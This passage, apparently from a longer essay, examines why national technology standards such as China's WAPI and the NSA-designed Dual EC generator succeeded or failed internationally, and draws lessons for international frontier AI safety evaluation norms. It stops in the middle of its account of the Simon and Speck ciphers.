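# Lessons from Failed National Technology Standards for International Frontier AI Safety Norms

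## What standards are and how one gains acceptance abroad

A technical standard is a shared written specification, such as the dimensions of a bank card, the thread of a screw or the numbering of books. Firms and engineers write most standards, and most spread abroad with little notice. A *nationally championed standard* is developed in one country and promoted abroad with that government's backing. Such standards have a mixed record. China's 2006 science and technology plan set the goal to "strive to make our country's technology standards international standards", as quoted in Gong and Zhang's *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, a background paper for the World Bank. In the same decade, WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks, lost an international ballot, and TD-SCDMA, a Chinese mobile-phone standard, had official approval but almost no foreign users.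 Other national standards did well abroad.

Artificial intelligence has again raised the question of how standards gain acceptance abroad. Several governments want common ways of testing the most capable AI systems for danger, and the few countries that build or examine those systems will probably draft the first tests. Whether other countries accept them depends on many factors unrelated to AI, and older technologies provide evidence about those factors.

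### Voluntary standards, binding rules and tests

*Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014), the World Trade Organization (WTO) handbook on the treaty of the same name, explains that standards are voluntary and technical regulations are mandatory. A limit on the lead in toy paint is a technical regulation, so a toy that exceeds it may not be sold. A specification for building a gas oven so that heat does not cause a leak can remain a standard, an example given in *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010). Buyers may look for it and large purchasers may insist on it, but the law does not require it. Legislators often write an existing standard into a regulation, which makes it mandatory. *Conformity assessment* is the WTO's term for checking that a product meets a standard or regulation. The supplier may declare that the product conforms, or an outside laboratory may certify it. Outside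 certification costs more, and some governments require it where the risk of harm is high.

Standards also serve different purposes. An *interoperability standard* lets products work together, so each user gains when others use it. A common hose coupling is one example. When fire swept Baltimore in 1904, many of the crews who came from Philadelphia, Washington and New York stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. A *measurement standard* fixes how to test something, so that people can compare the results. One such standard specifies the height, weight and sensor positions of crash-test dummies. Büthe and Mattli reported in 2010 that American and European regulators still required different dummies, although experts from both sides had agreed on a "World Side Impact Dummy" in 2004. A carmaker selling in both markets had to run two sets of tests.

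A hose with the wrong coupling is useless, but a car crash-tested with the wrong dummy still drives, though its maker has to pay for a second test. Because products work without a shared measurement standard, rival ones can coexist for decades. Governments can reduce the cost of repeat testing through *mutual recognition*, an agreement by which one country accepts test results or certificates issued in another.

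Most proposed AI safety standards are the same kind of standard as the dummies. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what such a system can do or tends to do, including dangerous activities such as breaking into computer networks. Its result depends on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out the model's full ability. A *threshold* is the test result or capability level at which a rule requires extra safeguards or a halt. The toy-paint case has the same two parts, a laboratory method for measuring lead and a legal maximum, and two governments could agree on the method while disagreeing on the maximum. In October 2025 Galante and Feldman, in *Technical Standards*, complained that a vendor can call its AI model "safe" and nobody has an authoritative way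 to check. The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI but contains no test of how dangerous a given model is.

### Recognition, adoption and failure

*Recognition* is formal approval of a standard by an international body, and *adoption* is its use by firms, governments or consumers. A standard can have either without the other. Microsoft Windows became the common operating system for personal computers because people bought it, without needing a committee's approval. A4 is the international standard paper size, but American offices still use "letter" paper.

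Formal recognition can still be valuable to a standard that already has users. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes the basic specifications of the Web, has submitted several of them for approval as international standards. According to the *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint information-technology committee of the two main standards organisations, industry consortia, some of whose standards the market has already widely accepted, seek the committee's approval for "increased international acceptance and legitimacy". Chinese official statistics use "adoption" to mean copying international standards into the national catalogue. Gong and Zhang report that China had adopted 8,621 international standards in this sense by 2001, 43.7 per cent of its national total, but this figure does not measure how many foreigners used Chinese standards.

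A nationally championed standard can fail because it is refused approval, because nobody uses it, or because it doesn't achieve what its government wanted. The third kind of failure is the hardest to judge because governments want several things at once, such as sales for domestic manufacturers, control over security, and a stronger position in the next negotiation. Licensing revenue also matters, because a company whose patented technology goes into a standard can charge everyone who builds to it. Galante and Feldman note that the Chinese equipment maker Huawei now earns more from licensing than it pays out.

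A standard can achieve some of these outcomes and miss others, so calling it a failure means little without specifying which goal it missed. WAPI did not gain international recognition, while TD-SCDMA gained it but was not adopted abroad. A standard could in principle spread worldwide and still disappoint its sponsor if foreign firms made the equipment and held the patents. A standard that no one abroad uses could also give domestic engineers the experience their government wanted.

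### Who takes part and who votes

According to Büthe and Mattli, about 80 per cent of international product standards come from two non-governmental organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two handle information technology together in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. Its members are countries, each represented by a *national body* that votes on its behalf. In late 2025, JTC 1 had 47 participating members, 58 observing members and more than 4,500 experts. Most experts in ISO and IEC work for companies, which pay for their travel but have no vote. According to the page of one subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 32, participating members must vote and observers cannot, and a final draft then goes to all the member bodies. Standards normally go through stages of drafting and comment, but a *fast track* sends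 a finished standard straight to an international ballot.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has 194 member states and over 1,000 other members, including companies and universities. Companies can buy full membership of its standards arm as "Sector Members". They can then take part in final decisions on standards, which associates and universities cannot do, according to the ITU's *Membership categories* table. Governments hold the formal vote, according to Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union*.

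3GPP, the partnership that produces the specifications for modern mobile networks, brings together seven standards organisations from Japan, China, Europe, the United States, South Korea and India. A company enters by joining one of the seven. Under the current working procedures (3GPP, 2025), technical groups first seek consensus. If that fails, the chair may call a vote, and a proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast to pass. Each member company has one vote, but affiliates of one corporation can join separately, so the rules cap a corporate group at 16 votes, and at 8 through any one partner. A company that misses three ordinary face-to-face meetings in a row loses its vote and has to attend at least two more to regain it.

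The IEEE, an engineers' association that produced the Wi-Fi standards, departs furthest from the national model. Its *Standards Board Bylaws* define a working-group participant as an individual or an organisation, and countries as such have no seat.

These rules affect how a government can promote a standard. In JTC 1, it can hope to direct only one vote, so it must win over other countries. In 3GPP, it needs many companies that keep attending and contributing, so a large domestic industry helps far more there than in ISO or IEC.

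### Legitimacy and the WTO's six principles

Foreign governments and firms that nobody can compel will follow a standard either because doing so benefits them or because they see the standard as legitimate. A standard has *legitimacy* when those asked to follow it believe that its makers had the right to set it and that it deserves to be followed. This belief usually depends on who took part, how they reached the decision, and whether the standard works, which political scientists call input, throughput and output legitimacy, respectively.

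Standards organisations rely heavily on procedure. Büthe and Mattli describe the usual process as several drafting stages, consensus, and a super-majority in the final vote, and they attribute it partly to a wish for legitimacy. In ISO and IEC, consensus means the absence of sustained opposition, not unanimity. Opposition counts only when a national body gives a technical reason for it, and committees have overruled objections that lacked one. Standards organisations do less well on participation. Meetings cost money, so most attendees come from rich countries and manufacturers, and few come from consumer groups and poorer countries. Wider participation also takes time, and JTC 1 concedes that many new standards start in private consortia because people think them easier and faster. The dissertation *The Politics of International Standardization*, a study of ISO, argues that democratic legitimation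 becomes more important as the organisation moves from technical into social subjects. AI safety is both a technical and a social subject.

Legitimacy acquired legal weight in 1995. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges member states to base regulations that affect market access on international standards whenever possible, so a country whose design becomes "international" gains an argument against every foreign rule that departs from it. The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards qualify. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it set out six principles for developing an international standard:

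- **Transparency.** Drafts, work programmes and results are open to interested parties in all WTO members, with time to comment.
- **Openness.** Relevant bodies from every WTO member can join without discrimination.
- **Impartiality and consensus.** All of them can contribute meaningfully, and the process does not favour a particular supplier, country or region.
- **Effectiveness and relevance.** The standard answers real regulatory and market needs and does not distort competition.
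- **Coherence.** Bodies avoid duplicating one another's work.
- **Development dimension.** Developing countries have a practical chance to take part.

Weiss (2016), writing on the site of the American standards organisation ASTM, concludes that a standard is international because of the process that produced it, whatever the body is called. That reading suits American organisations, many of which sell their standards worldwide from outside ISO and IEC, but it does follow from the principles, which describe how to work and don't name any organisation. The principles allow one country to draft a text, but the process must not shield that text from everyone else's objections.

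The agreement covers goods but excludes services and the specifications governments write for their own purchasing. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service than a good, so it is doubtful how far the duty to use international standards would apply to it.

### Procedure or power

*Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) contrasts technical rationality and power as explanations for why one specification becomes the international standard and another does not.

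The first, the procedure explanation, is that standards win acceptance through fair procedure and technical merit. The sociologists Loya and Boli stated it in its purest form in 1999. They argued that committee members are engineers who share a method, so when a problem is well defined and they exchange measurements openly, they can find the best solution and agree on it, and neither states nor firms can sway them much.

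The power explanation starts from the fact that a common standard may benefit everyone but still requires somebody to switch, which is one reason the world has not settled on one electric plug. The political scientists Krasner and Drezner argue that powerful states get others to do the switching. Galante and Feldman offer a current version of this argument. They count 233 leadership posts in ISO that China gained between 2013 and 2023, against 139 that the United States lost, and more than 100 bilateral standards agreements that China has signed, mostly with countries of the Global South. These figures measure effort and position, but they do not show that the Chinese proposals prevailed, or that they would have lost on merit.

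Büthe and Mattli argue that neither power nor the search for the best engineering answer fully explains how international standards are set. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed standards managers in five manufacturing industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain, and received 1,385 replies. Large majorities on both sides of the Atlantic expected standard-setting to move to the international level, but 93 per cent of European firms said it *should*, compared with only 52 per cent of American ones. Power does not easily explain this gap, since the two sides are about equally strong, and there should be no gap if committees simply found the best engineering answer.

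*The New Global Rulers* argues that a country's influence depends on how well its domestic institutions fit the international ones, because influence goes to countries that have timely information and present a single position. A European country usually has one national standards body, built much like ISO, which passes on news early and settles a single position. The United States has several hundred competing organisations that treat such news as a commercial asset. Europe's many votes to America's one do not fully explain the difference in influence, because votes come at the end and the survey found that American firms were already further from the first draft of new standards than European firms were. The survey is good evidence for steel and chemicals, but weaker evidence for telecommunications and software, which it did not cover, and for China, which it did not include.

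The fit between institutions also complicates the best evidence for the power explanation, because much of what Galante and Feldman describe, ministries that coordinate and engineers who arrive with a unified proposal, is what Büthe and Mattli would call good organisation. WAPI lost despite a vast home market and a determined state, which a simple theory of power does not easily explain. Nor does a simple theory of procedure easily explain why foreign operators mostly ignored TD-SCDMA, which went through the proper international channel. Defenders of the power theory can answer that a stronger state stood in WAPI's way, and defenders of the procedural theory can answer that TD-SCDMA was the weaker technology. To choose between the theories, we need to know who objected, what reasons they gave, and what buyers did when they were free to choose.

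## Compulsory use at home: China's WAPI rule of 2003

WAPI, short for WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure, is the security component of China's standard for wireless local area networks (WLANs). It checks the identity of devices that try to connect and encrypts the traffic. The rest of the Chinese standard closely followed the IEEE's 802.11 standards, known to the public as Wi-Fi, so the dispute concerned only the security component.

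That component, Wi-Fi's original Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), did need replacing. It used a weak 40-bit key that everyone on a network shared, and cryptographers had found serious flaws in it. *WAPI* (Gao, 2008) traces the Chinese response to June 2001, when the Ministry of Information Industry published a plan for national wireless standards. Two months later the ministry formed a working group, BWIPS, whose members included state research institutes and the manufacturers Huawei, Lenovo and Founder. The ministry thought poor security was keeping companies and government offices away from wireless networks. IEEE engineers also considered WEP inadequate and were writing a successor, 802.11i, but they did not approve it until 2004. The fix available in 2003, Wi-Fi Protected Access, was a stopgap.

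Money was a second motive. Gao puts the profit margins of most Chinese high-tech manufacturers at 2 to 3 per cent, because they assembled products around foreign components and technology. Eastwood, speaking on an American panel about the case, quoted a Chinese official's warning that without their own patents "domestic makers are vulnerable to patent disputes". *Imitation Innovation Irritation*, a China Daily article by Peng, reports that China had also developed a video disc, EVD, to save its producers the 1 billion yuan a year they would otherwise pay foreign owners of DVD patents. The evidence that royalties drove WAPI in particular is weaker. Kan Kaili, a Beijing telecoms professor, told Peng that there was little profit in Wi-Fi as a standard.

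### From national standard to condition of sale

The Standardization Administration of China published WAPI as part of two national standards, GB 15629.11 and GB 15629.1102, on 12 May 2003. In July the ministry announced that China would accept only WAPI products. On 26 November two agencies decreed that no one could make, import or sell non-compliant WLAN equipment from 1 December. When foreign suppliers asked for time to study the technology, the agencies gave them until 1 June 2004.

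The licensing terms did more damage than the deadline. The government treated the encryption algorithm as a state secret and released it to eleven Chinese companies, including Huawei, Lenovo and Founder. A foreign firm could sell WLAN equipment in China only through a manufacturing agreement with one of the eleven. Some American accounts put the number of licensees at two dozen, but all describe the same arrangement. Anne Stevenson-Yang, who ran the Beijing office of an American technology trade group, pointed out in ARN's *Controversy over Chinese WLAN standard deepens* that the licensees had no obligation to license anyone. Many of them competed with the foreign firms that needed their help, and they could ask to see those firms' designs.

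A technical compromise was still possible. On 23 November the chairman of the IEEE's local network committee wrote to the Chinese authorities that a compulsory standard would raise costs and limit choice. According to Gao, he also conceded that 802.11 security needed work and offered to incorporate WAPI into 802.11i. The decree followed three days later. Stevenson-Yang asked "Where's the flexibility?", noting that the Chinese standard was already in force.

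### The coalition against the rule

In January 2004 the Telecommunications Industry Association (2004), an American trade group, complained to the US government that China had not notified the WTO of the standards. It asked for at least 60 days to comment and said that 6 to 12 months was more realistic for companies that had to redesign hardware and software. It also urged China to join the work on 802.11i.

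Broadcom, Intel and Texas Instruments then said they would stop selling the affected chips in China after 31 May. Broadcom, the largest maker of WLAN chips, worried that it would have to disclose its intellectual property. Intel gave technical reasons in RCR Wireless News' *Intel, Bush administration get tougher on China*, including doubts about interoperability and performance, but a Chinese official confirmed to Gao that the royalties China asked for were too high for Intel. The chairman of the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry body that promotes Wi-Fi, threatened that its members would ship no WLAN equipment to China.

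American business groups raised the matter with the US government. On 3 March the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, the Secretary of Commerce, Donald Evans, and the US Trade Representative, Robert Zoellick, wrote jointly to two Chinese vice premiers. In the extract reproduced in *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), they objected that China would be the only country to mandate a particular encryption standard for ordinary consumers, and that compelled joint ventures and technology transfer appeared to breach its WTO commitments. The threat of litigation was credible because the United States opened a WTO case that same month over China's tax on imported chips.

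RCR Wireless News reported that American officials were also pressing South Korea, an ally, over a mobile software platform that would have excluded a product of the American company Qualcomm. Rollins, who worked for an American industry association, said the association's concern with WAPI "was bigger than China" because companies feared that other governments would copy the rule.

China had few products to replace the missing imports. By April only Founder had obtained certification for WAPI products, and two ministry officials told Gao that its access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment and cost too much to produce. Updegrove (2004), in *Breaking Down Trade Barriers*, suspects that the chip makers' refusal influenced Beijing more than the letter did, since by then the deadline threatened China's own wireless networks. The timing fits this view, but the record does not show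 which pressure mattered more.

### The settlement of April 2004

The two governments settled the matter on 21 April 2004 at the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, their regular forum for trade disputes. According to the summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative, USTR (2004), China promised to suspend the WAPI mandate indefinitely, revise the standard in light of Chinese and foreign comments, and take part in international standards work on wireless encryption.

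China made related promises about third-generation (3G) mobile networks, for which it was developing its own standard, TD-SCDMA. It declared itself neutral between 3G technologies, said operators could choose their own standard, and promised to keep its regulators out of royalty negotiations with patent holders. By the end of the year, American trade officials believed the Chinese government was still pushing for its own standard to be used.

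Gao reports that in return the United States made it easier to export some high-tech products to China and supported China's wish to gain "market economy status" in the WTO. The USTR summary refers readers elsewhere for the results on export controls and structural issues, so the published list of Chinese concessions covers only part of the bargain.

The suspension did not withdraw the standard. BWIPS announced the next day that WAPI would go ahead in a new way, and in July China applied to ISO and IEC for international approval.

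### Did the rule break WTO law?

No WTO panel ever ruled on WAPI, because the dispute was settled first. *China's WAPI Policy*, a 2005 law review article by Cromer, argues that China would have lost. The rule was compulsory and specified a product characteristic, which made it a technical regulation under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. China therefore had to base it on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Cromer treats Wi-Fi as the relevant standard. In a 2002 dispute over sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body had held that an international standard need not rest on consensus, so China could not defend itself by saying that it had never accepted Wi-Fi.

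This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. ISO and IEC had approved the basic 802.11 standard, but they did not approve 802.11i until 2006. The international standard in December 2003 therefore still relied on WEP, which the IEEE itself was replacing. The complaining country would have had to prove that this standard was adequate for China's security aims. China could also have argued that it did use 802.11 as its basis and changed only the defective part.

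The failure to notify is harder to defend. The agreement requires governments to give notice of a planned regulation that departs from international standards and may significantly affect trade, and to allow time for comment. A government facing an urgent security problem may skip the advance notice but must still notify the WTO once it adopts the measure. China had spent two years preparing WAPI and never notified the WTO of it.

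China's weakest point was *national treatment*, the duty to treat imported goods no less favourably than similar domestic ones. Foreign suppliers needed licences from their Chinese competitors, while the government gave the algorithm directly to selected domestic firms. This objection holds even if WAPI was the better technology. Cromer adds that the government could have licensed every manufacturer itself on equal terms, so the arrangement restricted trade more than security required.

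Two general exceptions might have excused a breach. One covers measures necessary to enforce otherwise lawful domestic rules, but it does not protect arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. Cromer expects China would have failed on that ground. The other covers essential security interests. When Cromer wrote, no panel had interpreted it, and China could have claimed to be the sole judge of its own security. That claim became harder to make in 2019, when a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether the exception's conditions were met. Those conditions concern nuclear materials, military supply, and war or another emergency in international relations, and a peacetime rule for office and home networks fits none of them well. A separate clause that lets a government withhold information vital to its security might have protected the secret algorithm, but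 it would not have justified an import ban.

### WAPI inside China after 2004

The government next turned to buyers it controlled, and in December 2005 three ministries ordered public bodies to give priority to domestic WLAN technology. This was legally safer because China had not joined the WTO agreement on government purchasing. The government also signalled that it would license foreign companies, but Gao found that the main foreign manufacturers still had no interest in joining the alliance of 22 Chinese organisations set up to promote WAPI.

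The ministry later required WAPI in mobile phones too. A handset needs official approval before it can go on sale in China, and until 2009 the ministry approved none that could connect to a WLAN, so foreign makers disabled Wi-Fi in the models they sold there. In 2009 it began to approve such phones if they supported WAPI as well as Wi-Fi. In the WTO document *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009), American officials objected that China had again not notified the requirement and that, according to Chinese officials, no written measure contained it. The trade-policy institute ECIPE also lists the requirement as unpublished, but describes it as covering all wireless equipment, which is broader than the American complaint.

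Manufacturers complied. Peng reported that Motorola had introduced two phones with both systems, and that Broadcom had started updating its chips for WAPI in November 2009. Apple's iPhone went on sale in China in October 2009 without Wi-Fi. By spring 2010, regulators had cleared the radio frequencies for what appeared to be an iPhone that supported WAPI, according to MacRumors' *Apple Continues to Make Progress on Chinese Wi-Fi-Capable iPhone* (2010).

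Few people seem to have used WAPI. Li Mofang, a former chief engineer of China Mobile, the country's largest operator, told Peng that it "still isn't in wide use, even in China". Marbridge Daily's *Rumor* (2011) reports that a source at a provincial operator told a Chinese newspaper that year that all the operator's public wireless equipment supported WAPI but that the operator had never activated it. One anonymous source is slight evidence, and nobody seems to have published usage figures, but Li had little reason to understate WAPI's use, since China Mobile was supporting it. In a 2009 Chinese survey, 58 per cent of buyers of smuggled 3G phones said that Wi-Fi had attracted them.

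### Compulsion as a lever

Most of the objections raised in early 2004 would have applied even if WAPI's cipher had been excellent. Suppliers feared depending on competitors, handing over designs and building a separate product for one country. Few outsiders could judge WAPI on its merits, because China had not given the algorithm to foreign chip makers. The decree required every supplier to comply by a set date or leave the market, which gave the competitors Intel, Broadcom and Texas Instruments a common interest in opposing it before any of them could test the technology. It also drew in the US government, which cared about exports and precedent but had no reason to care how Chinese laptops encrypted their traffic.

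The 2009 phone rule was also compulsory, and the US government protested, yet manufacturers added WAPI without a boycott. This rule let phones keep Wi-Fi, and a Motorola engineer told Peng that adding WAPI took only a software update. Several things had changed at once, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most, but it suggests that the main reasons for the refusal in 2004 were the exclusion of Wi-Fi and the forced partnerships.

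Defenders of compulsion can reasonably reply that a latecomer has no other way to get its standard adopted. Wi-Fi already had users, and by 2006, according to the IEEE, more than 200 million devices worldwide could run 802.11i. A voluntary Chinese alternative would have started with none. Chinese officials also did not want to depend on foreign technology indefinitely, and *Globalization and the Technology Standards Game* (Gibson, 2007) records their complaint that adopting international standards can mean paying royalties to foreign patent owners. The IEEE offered to incorporate WAPI only after the ministry had announced that it would refuse Wi-Fi. Without that threat, Chinese engineers might have had to argue their case from a weak position in an IEEE working group.

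The threat won China a hearing, and the phone rule put WAPI into foreign products. But a phone uses WAPI only when the network it joins does too, and operators and customers already had Wi-Fi, which worked everywhere else. The home market also gave China less leverage in 2004 than its size suggested, because China imported 85 per cent of the semiconductors in its wireless devices, by Updegrove's figure, and some of the companies that made them were among those it most needed to persuade.

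## Undisclosed designs: why some national ciphers were rejected and others accepted

The April 2004 settlement removed the deadline for WAPI, but hardly anyone outside the Chinese government and its licensees had seen the standard's cipher, the procedure that scrambles data so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Nobody can prove that a practical cipher is secure, so cryptographers come to trust one after capable people have attacked it in public for years without success. They also expect it to hold even against an attacker who knows everything except the key. A government that keeps the design secret therefore prevents the public testing that would provide the main evidence that the cipher works.

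Chinese and American agencies have both withheld parts of designs that they wanted others to adopt, and both countries have also opened designs to public attack. Each country has had some ciphers accepted and others rejected, so nationality alone cannot explain the outcomes.

### WAPI and its secret cipher

One part of WAPI, called WAI, checks identities, and another, called WPI, encrypts traffic. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 6's *WAPI TR Sample Draft* (2008) describes WAI as an exchange between a user's device, the wireless access point it connects to and an authentication server that both trust. The device and the access point each hold a certificate, a file that ties an identity to a cryptographic key.

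1. The access point sends the device a message that starts the process.
2. The device replies with its certificate.
3. The access point forwards both certificates to the server.
4. The server checks them and returns a signed result.
5. The access point passes the result to the device, and the two now share a base key.

Three more messages turn the base key into a fresh key for that device's traffic, and two more deliver a key for broadcasts. The access point blocks all other data until authentication succeeds. Small networks can use a password instead of certificates.

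Under WEP, an early Wi-Fi security protocol, a device could not verify an access point's identity, so an attacker could set up a false one. WAPI added this check. The signatures in its 2008 draft use published algorithms from American standards, so foreign engineers could examine this part of the design.

Reviewers could not examine WAPI's encryption because China kept the cipher, SMS4, secret until January 2006, although it had been asking ISO and IEC to approve WAPI for the previous 18 months. SMS4 encrypts 128-bit blocks with a 128-bit key. It is the only cipher the draft defines for WPI, the part of WAPI that protects each packet.

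The secrecy shut out open-source developers as well as foreign chip makers. According to the Linux Wireless documentation's *WAPI Overview*, developers could not add WAPI to Linux, the open-source operating system, while the cipher was classified. In 2005 China's national body answered such complaints by arguing that WAPI specified only an interface for a cipher, so other countries could use their own and only China would use SMS4. This meant other governments would not have to trust SMS4 at home, but it did not help manufacturers that wanted to sell laptops in China. It also meant that two devices could both comply with the standard and still be unable to communicate with each other.

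China released SMS4 while the international ballot on WAPI was under way, and the document was in Chinese. In March 2006, just after the ballot had gone against WAPI, Strombergson (2006), in *ISO rejects WAPI (for now)*, asked a cryptographers' mailing list whether anyone had analysed the cipher, having found almost nothing. Three months later Wagner (2006), a Berkeley cryptographer who follows such matters closely, still described SMS4 as secret in *Chinese WAPI protocol?*. Marcos el Ruptor (2006) corrected the error within hours, but SMS4 had kept its reputation for secrecy after its release.

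Publication helped the cipher in the long run. Cryptanalysts began publishing attacks on shortened versions in 2007, and none has come close to breaking all 32 rounds. *The SM4 Block Cipher Algorithm And Its Modes Of Operations* (Tse and Wong, 2017) records that China renamed the cipher SM4 in 2012 and made it a national standard in its own right in 2016. The paper gives 2017 as the year of ISO approval, but the text was then still a draft, and ISO and IEC published it in 2021. By that time China also had far more influence in the standards bodies, so openness does not fully explain the cipher's acceptance. Openness was still necessary, because the committee could not have published a cipher that China refused to show it.

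### Dual EC and the origin of one constant

Computers need random numbers to make keys. They gather a little true randomness and stretch it with a *generator*, a fixed procedure with an internal state that changes after each output. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output, including the secret keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, designed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce, published it as a US standard in 2006.

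Dual EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together by a fixed rule. To multiply a point by a whole number is to add it to itself that many times. This is easy to do and, at the sizes in the standard, infeasible to undo: given *Q* and *sQ*, nobody knows a practical way to find *s*. When the state is *s*, the generator produces:

- **the output**, which is the x-coordinate of *sQ* with its top 16 bits removed;
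- **the next state**, which is the x-coordinate of *sP*.

An eavesdropper who sees the output can reconstruct the point *sQ* but not *s*, so the next state should stay secret. But an eavesdropper who also knows a number *d* for which *P = dQ* can multiply the reconstructed point by *d* to get *d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP*, and the x-coordinate of *sP* is the next state.

If *Q* and *P* were the ordinary numbers 5 and 15, *d* would be 3. With a state of 4, the output would be 4 × 5 = 20 and the next state would be 4 × 15 = 60, which the attacker could calculate as 3 × 20. Anyone could find *d* by dividing 15 by 5, but nobody can do that division in practice on the curve, so only someone who knew *d* when choosing the points would have it.

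The 16 missing bits hardly slow the attacker, who can try all 65,536 possibilities. About half do not correspond to any point on the curve, and the attacker can find the right one among the rest by checking them against the next few bytes of output. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, tested this by replacing the official *Q* with one whose secret number they knew. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

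No outside reviewer could rule out such a key. On this curve every point is a multiple of every other, so a suitable *d* always exists, and the question is whether anyone knows it. A designer can pick a secret number *e*, publish *Q = eP*, and easily compute *d* from *e*. The resulting *Q* looks like one picked at random. To check, a reviewer would have to calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*, and if that were possible the generator would be insecure anyway.

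The designer could have settled the doubt by deriving *Q* from a public starting value through a one-way function, which would have prevented anyone from choosing the secret number first. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) says that NIST's standards contained such a method but that apparently no one ever used it. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and co-author of the standard, had asked about *Q* in October 2004. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied by email that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. Johnson added that the NSA had "kyboshed" generating *Q* openly and forbidden public discussion of the idea.

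### How Dual EC passed

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace how the Dual EC design reached an international standard. In 2003, the ISO/IEC security subcommittee, SC 27, had a draft on random-number generation that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. Only the United States objected to the whole document, and it attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with its two points. The subcommittee included Dual EC in the standard it published in 2005.

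NIST finished its own version in June 2006. None of the documents it published at the time identified the NSA as the source of Dual EC. Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and in the spring of 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands showed that its output was measurably biased. NIST kept it in the standard. The standard explained how users could generate their own points but advised them not to, and NIST refused certification, which federal buyers require, to any product that used self-generated points.

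Two employees of the Canadian firm Certicom had identified the possible back door by January 2005, and Ferguson, a Microsoft cryptographer, reported it that year to the American committee drafting a parallel standard. It became public in August 2007, when Ferguson and a Microsoft colleague, Dan Shumow, gave a short talk at the annual Crypto conference. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting anything and did not know whether the designer held the key. That November, Schneier wrote for a wider audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor".

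NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it left the standard in place. This wrongly put the burden of proof on the standard's critics, since only the NSA could have had such evidence. The NSA had told the drafters that it generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices to qualify for certification. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2014), NIST issued 73 validation certificates for Dual EC products between July 2008 and March 2014.

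In September 2013 the *New York Times*, citing documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. The following April, NIST (2014) announced that it had dropped Dual EC from the draft of its revised standard, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm". It published the final version, without Dual EC, in June 2015.

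Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency holds *d*. Richard George, a former technical director there, argued in 2014 that an attack would be hard in practice, and challenged critics to generate their own parameters and show that it worked. Bernstein and colleagues describe such a test, in which they and other researchers put points with a known *d* into four widely available software libraries and attacked the encrypted connections that protect websites. Using 16 processors, they broke connections made with RSA's C library in under three seconds and with its Java library in about an hour. Together with the Snowden documents and the advice not to discuss an open *Q*, this result makes a strong but circumstantial case against the NSA.

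An outsider can also take over a back door. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that someone had altered the code of its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the constant *Q* in Juniper's version of Dual EC. Because Juniper had already built this weak generator into its products, the intruder only needed to change that constant.

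Kelsey attributes the failure mainly to NIST's reliance on the NSA for expertise it lacked, and to an editing committee that ignored or played down outside comments. In its 2014 report, NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology told the agency to hire more cryptographers, develop the ability to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when warranted, and hold open competitions where appropriate. NIST also promised to name every co-author of its future standards.

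### Simon and Speck: open ciphers without reasons

The NSA published two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, the month the first Snowden stories appeared. It designed them for cheap devices with little computing power, Simon for hardware and Speck for software. Unlike SMS4, they were fully public from the start. But ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* notes that the agency published neither a security analysis nor an explanation of its design choices, both of which cryptographers treat as mandatory for a new cipher.

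In October 2014 the cryptography group of SC 27 considered a proposal to add the NSA's Simon and Speck to its standard for lightweight ciphers. The United States and Russia supported it, while Germany and Norway objected. Two NSA employees from the design team became the project's editors, which made them responsible for resolving other countries' comments on their own ciphers. Most public detail about the later meetings comes from delegates who opposed the ciphers, though the ballots and formal replies to comments support the outline of their account.

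Delegates repeatedly asked for a design rationale. At a 2015 meeting in Jaipur, one editor replied that providing it was not the designer's job. After the ballot of early 2017 failed, the editors promised a rationale and released it that June, after which the argument centred on a single number.

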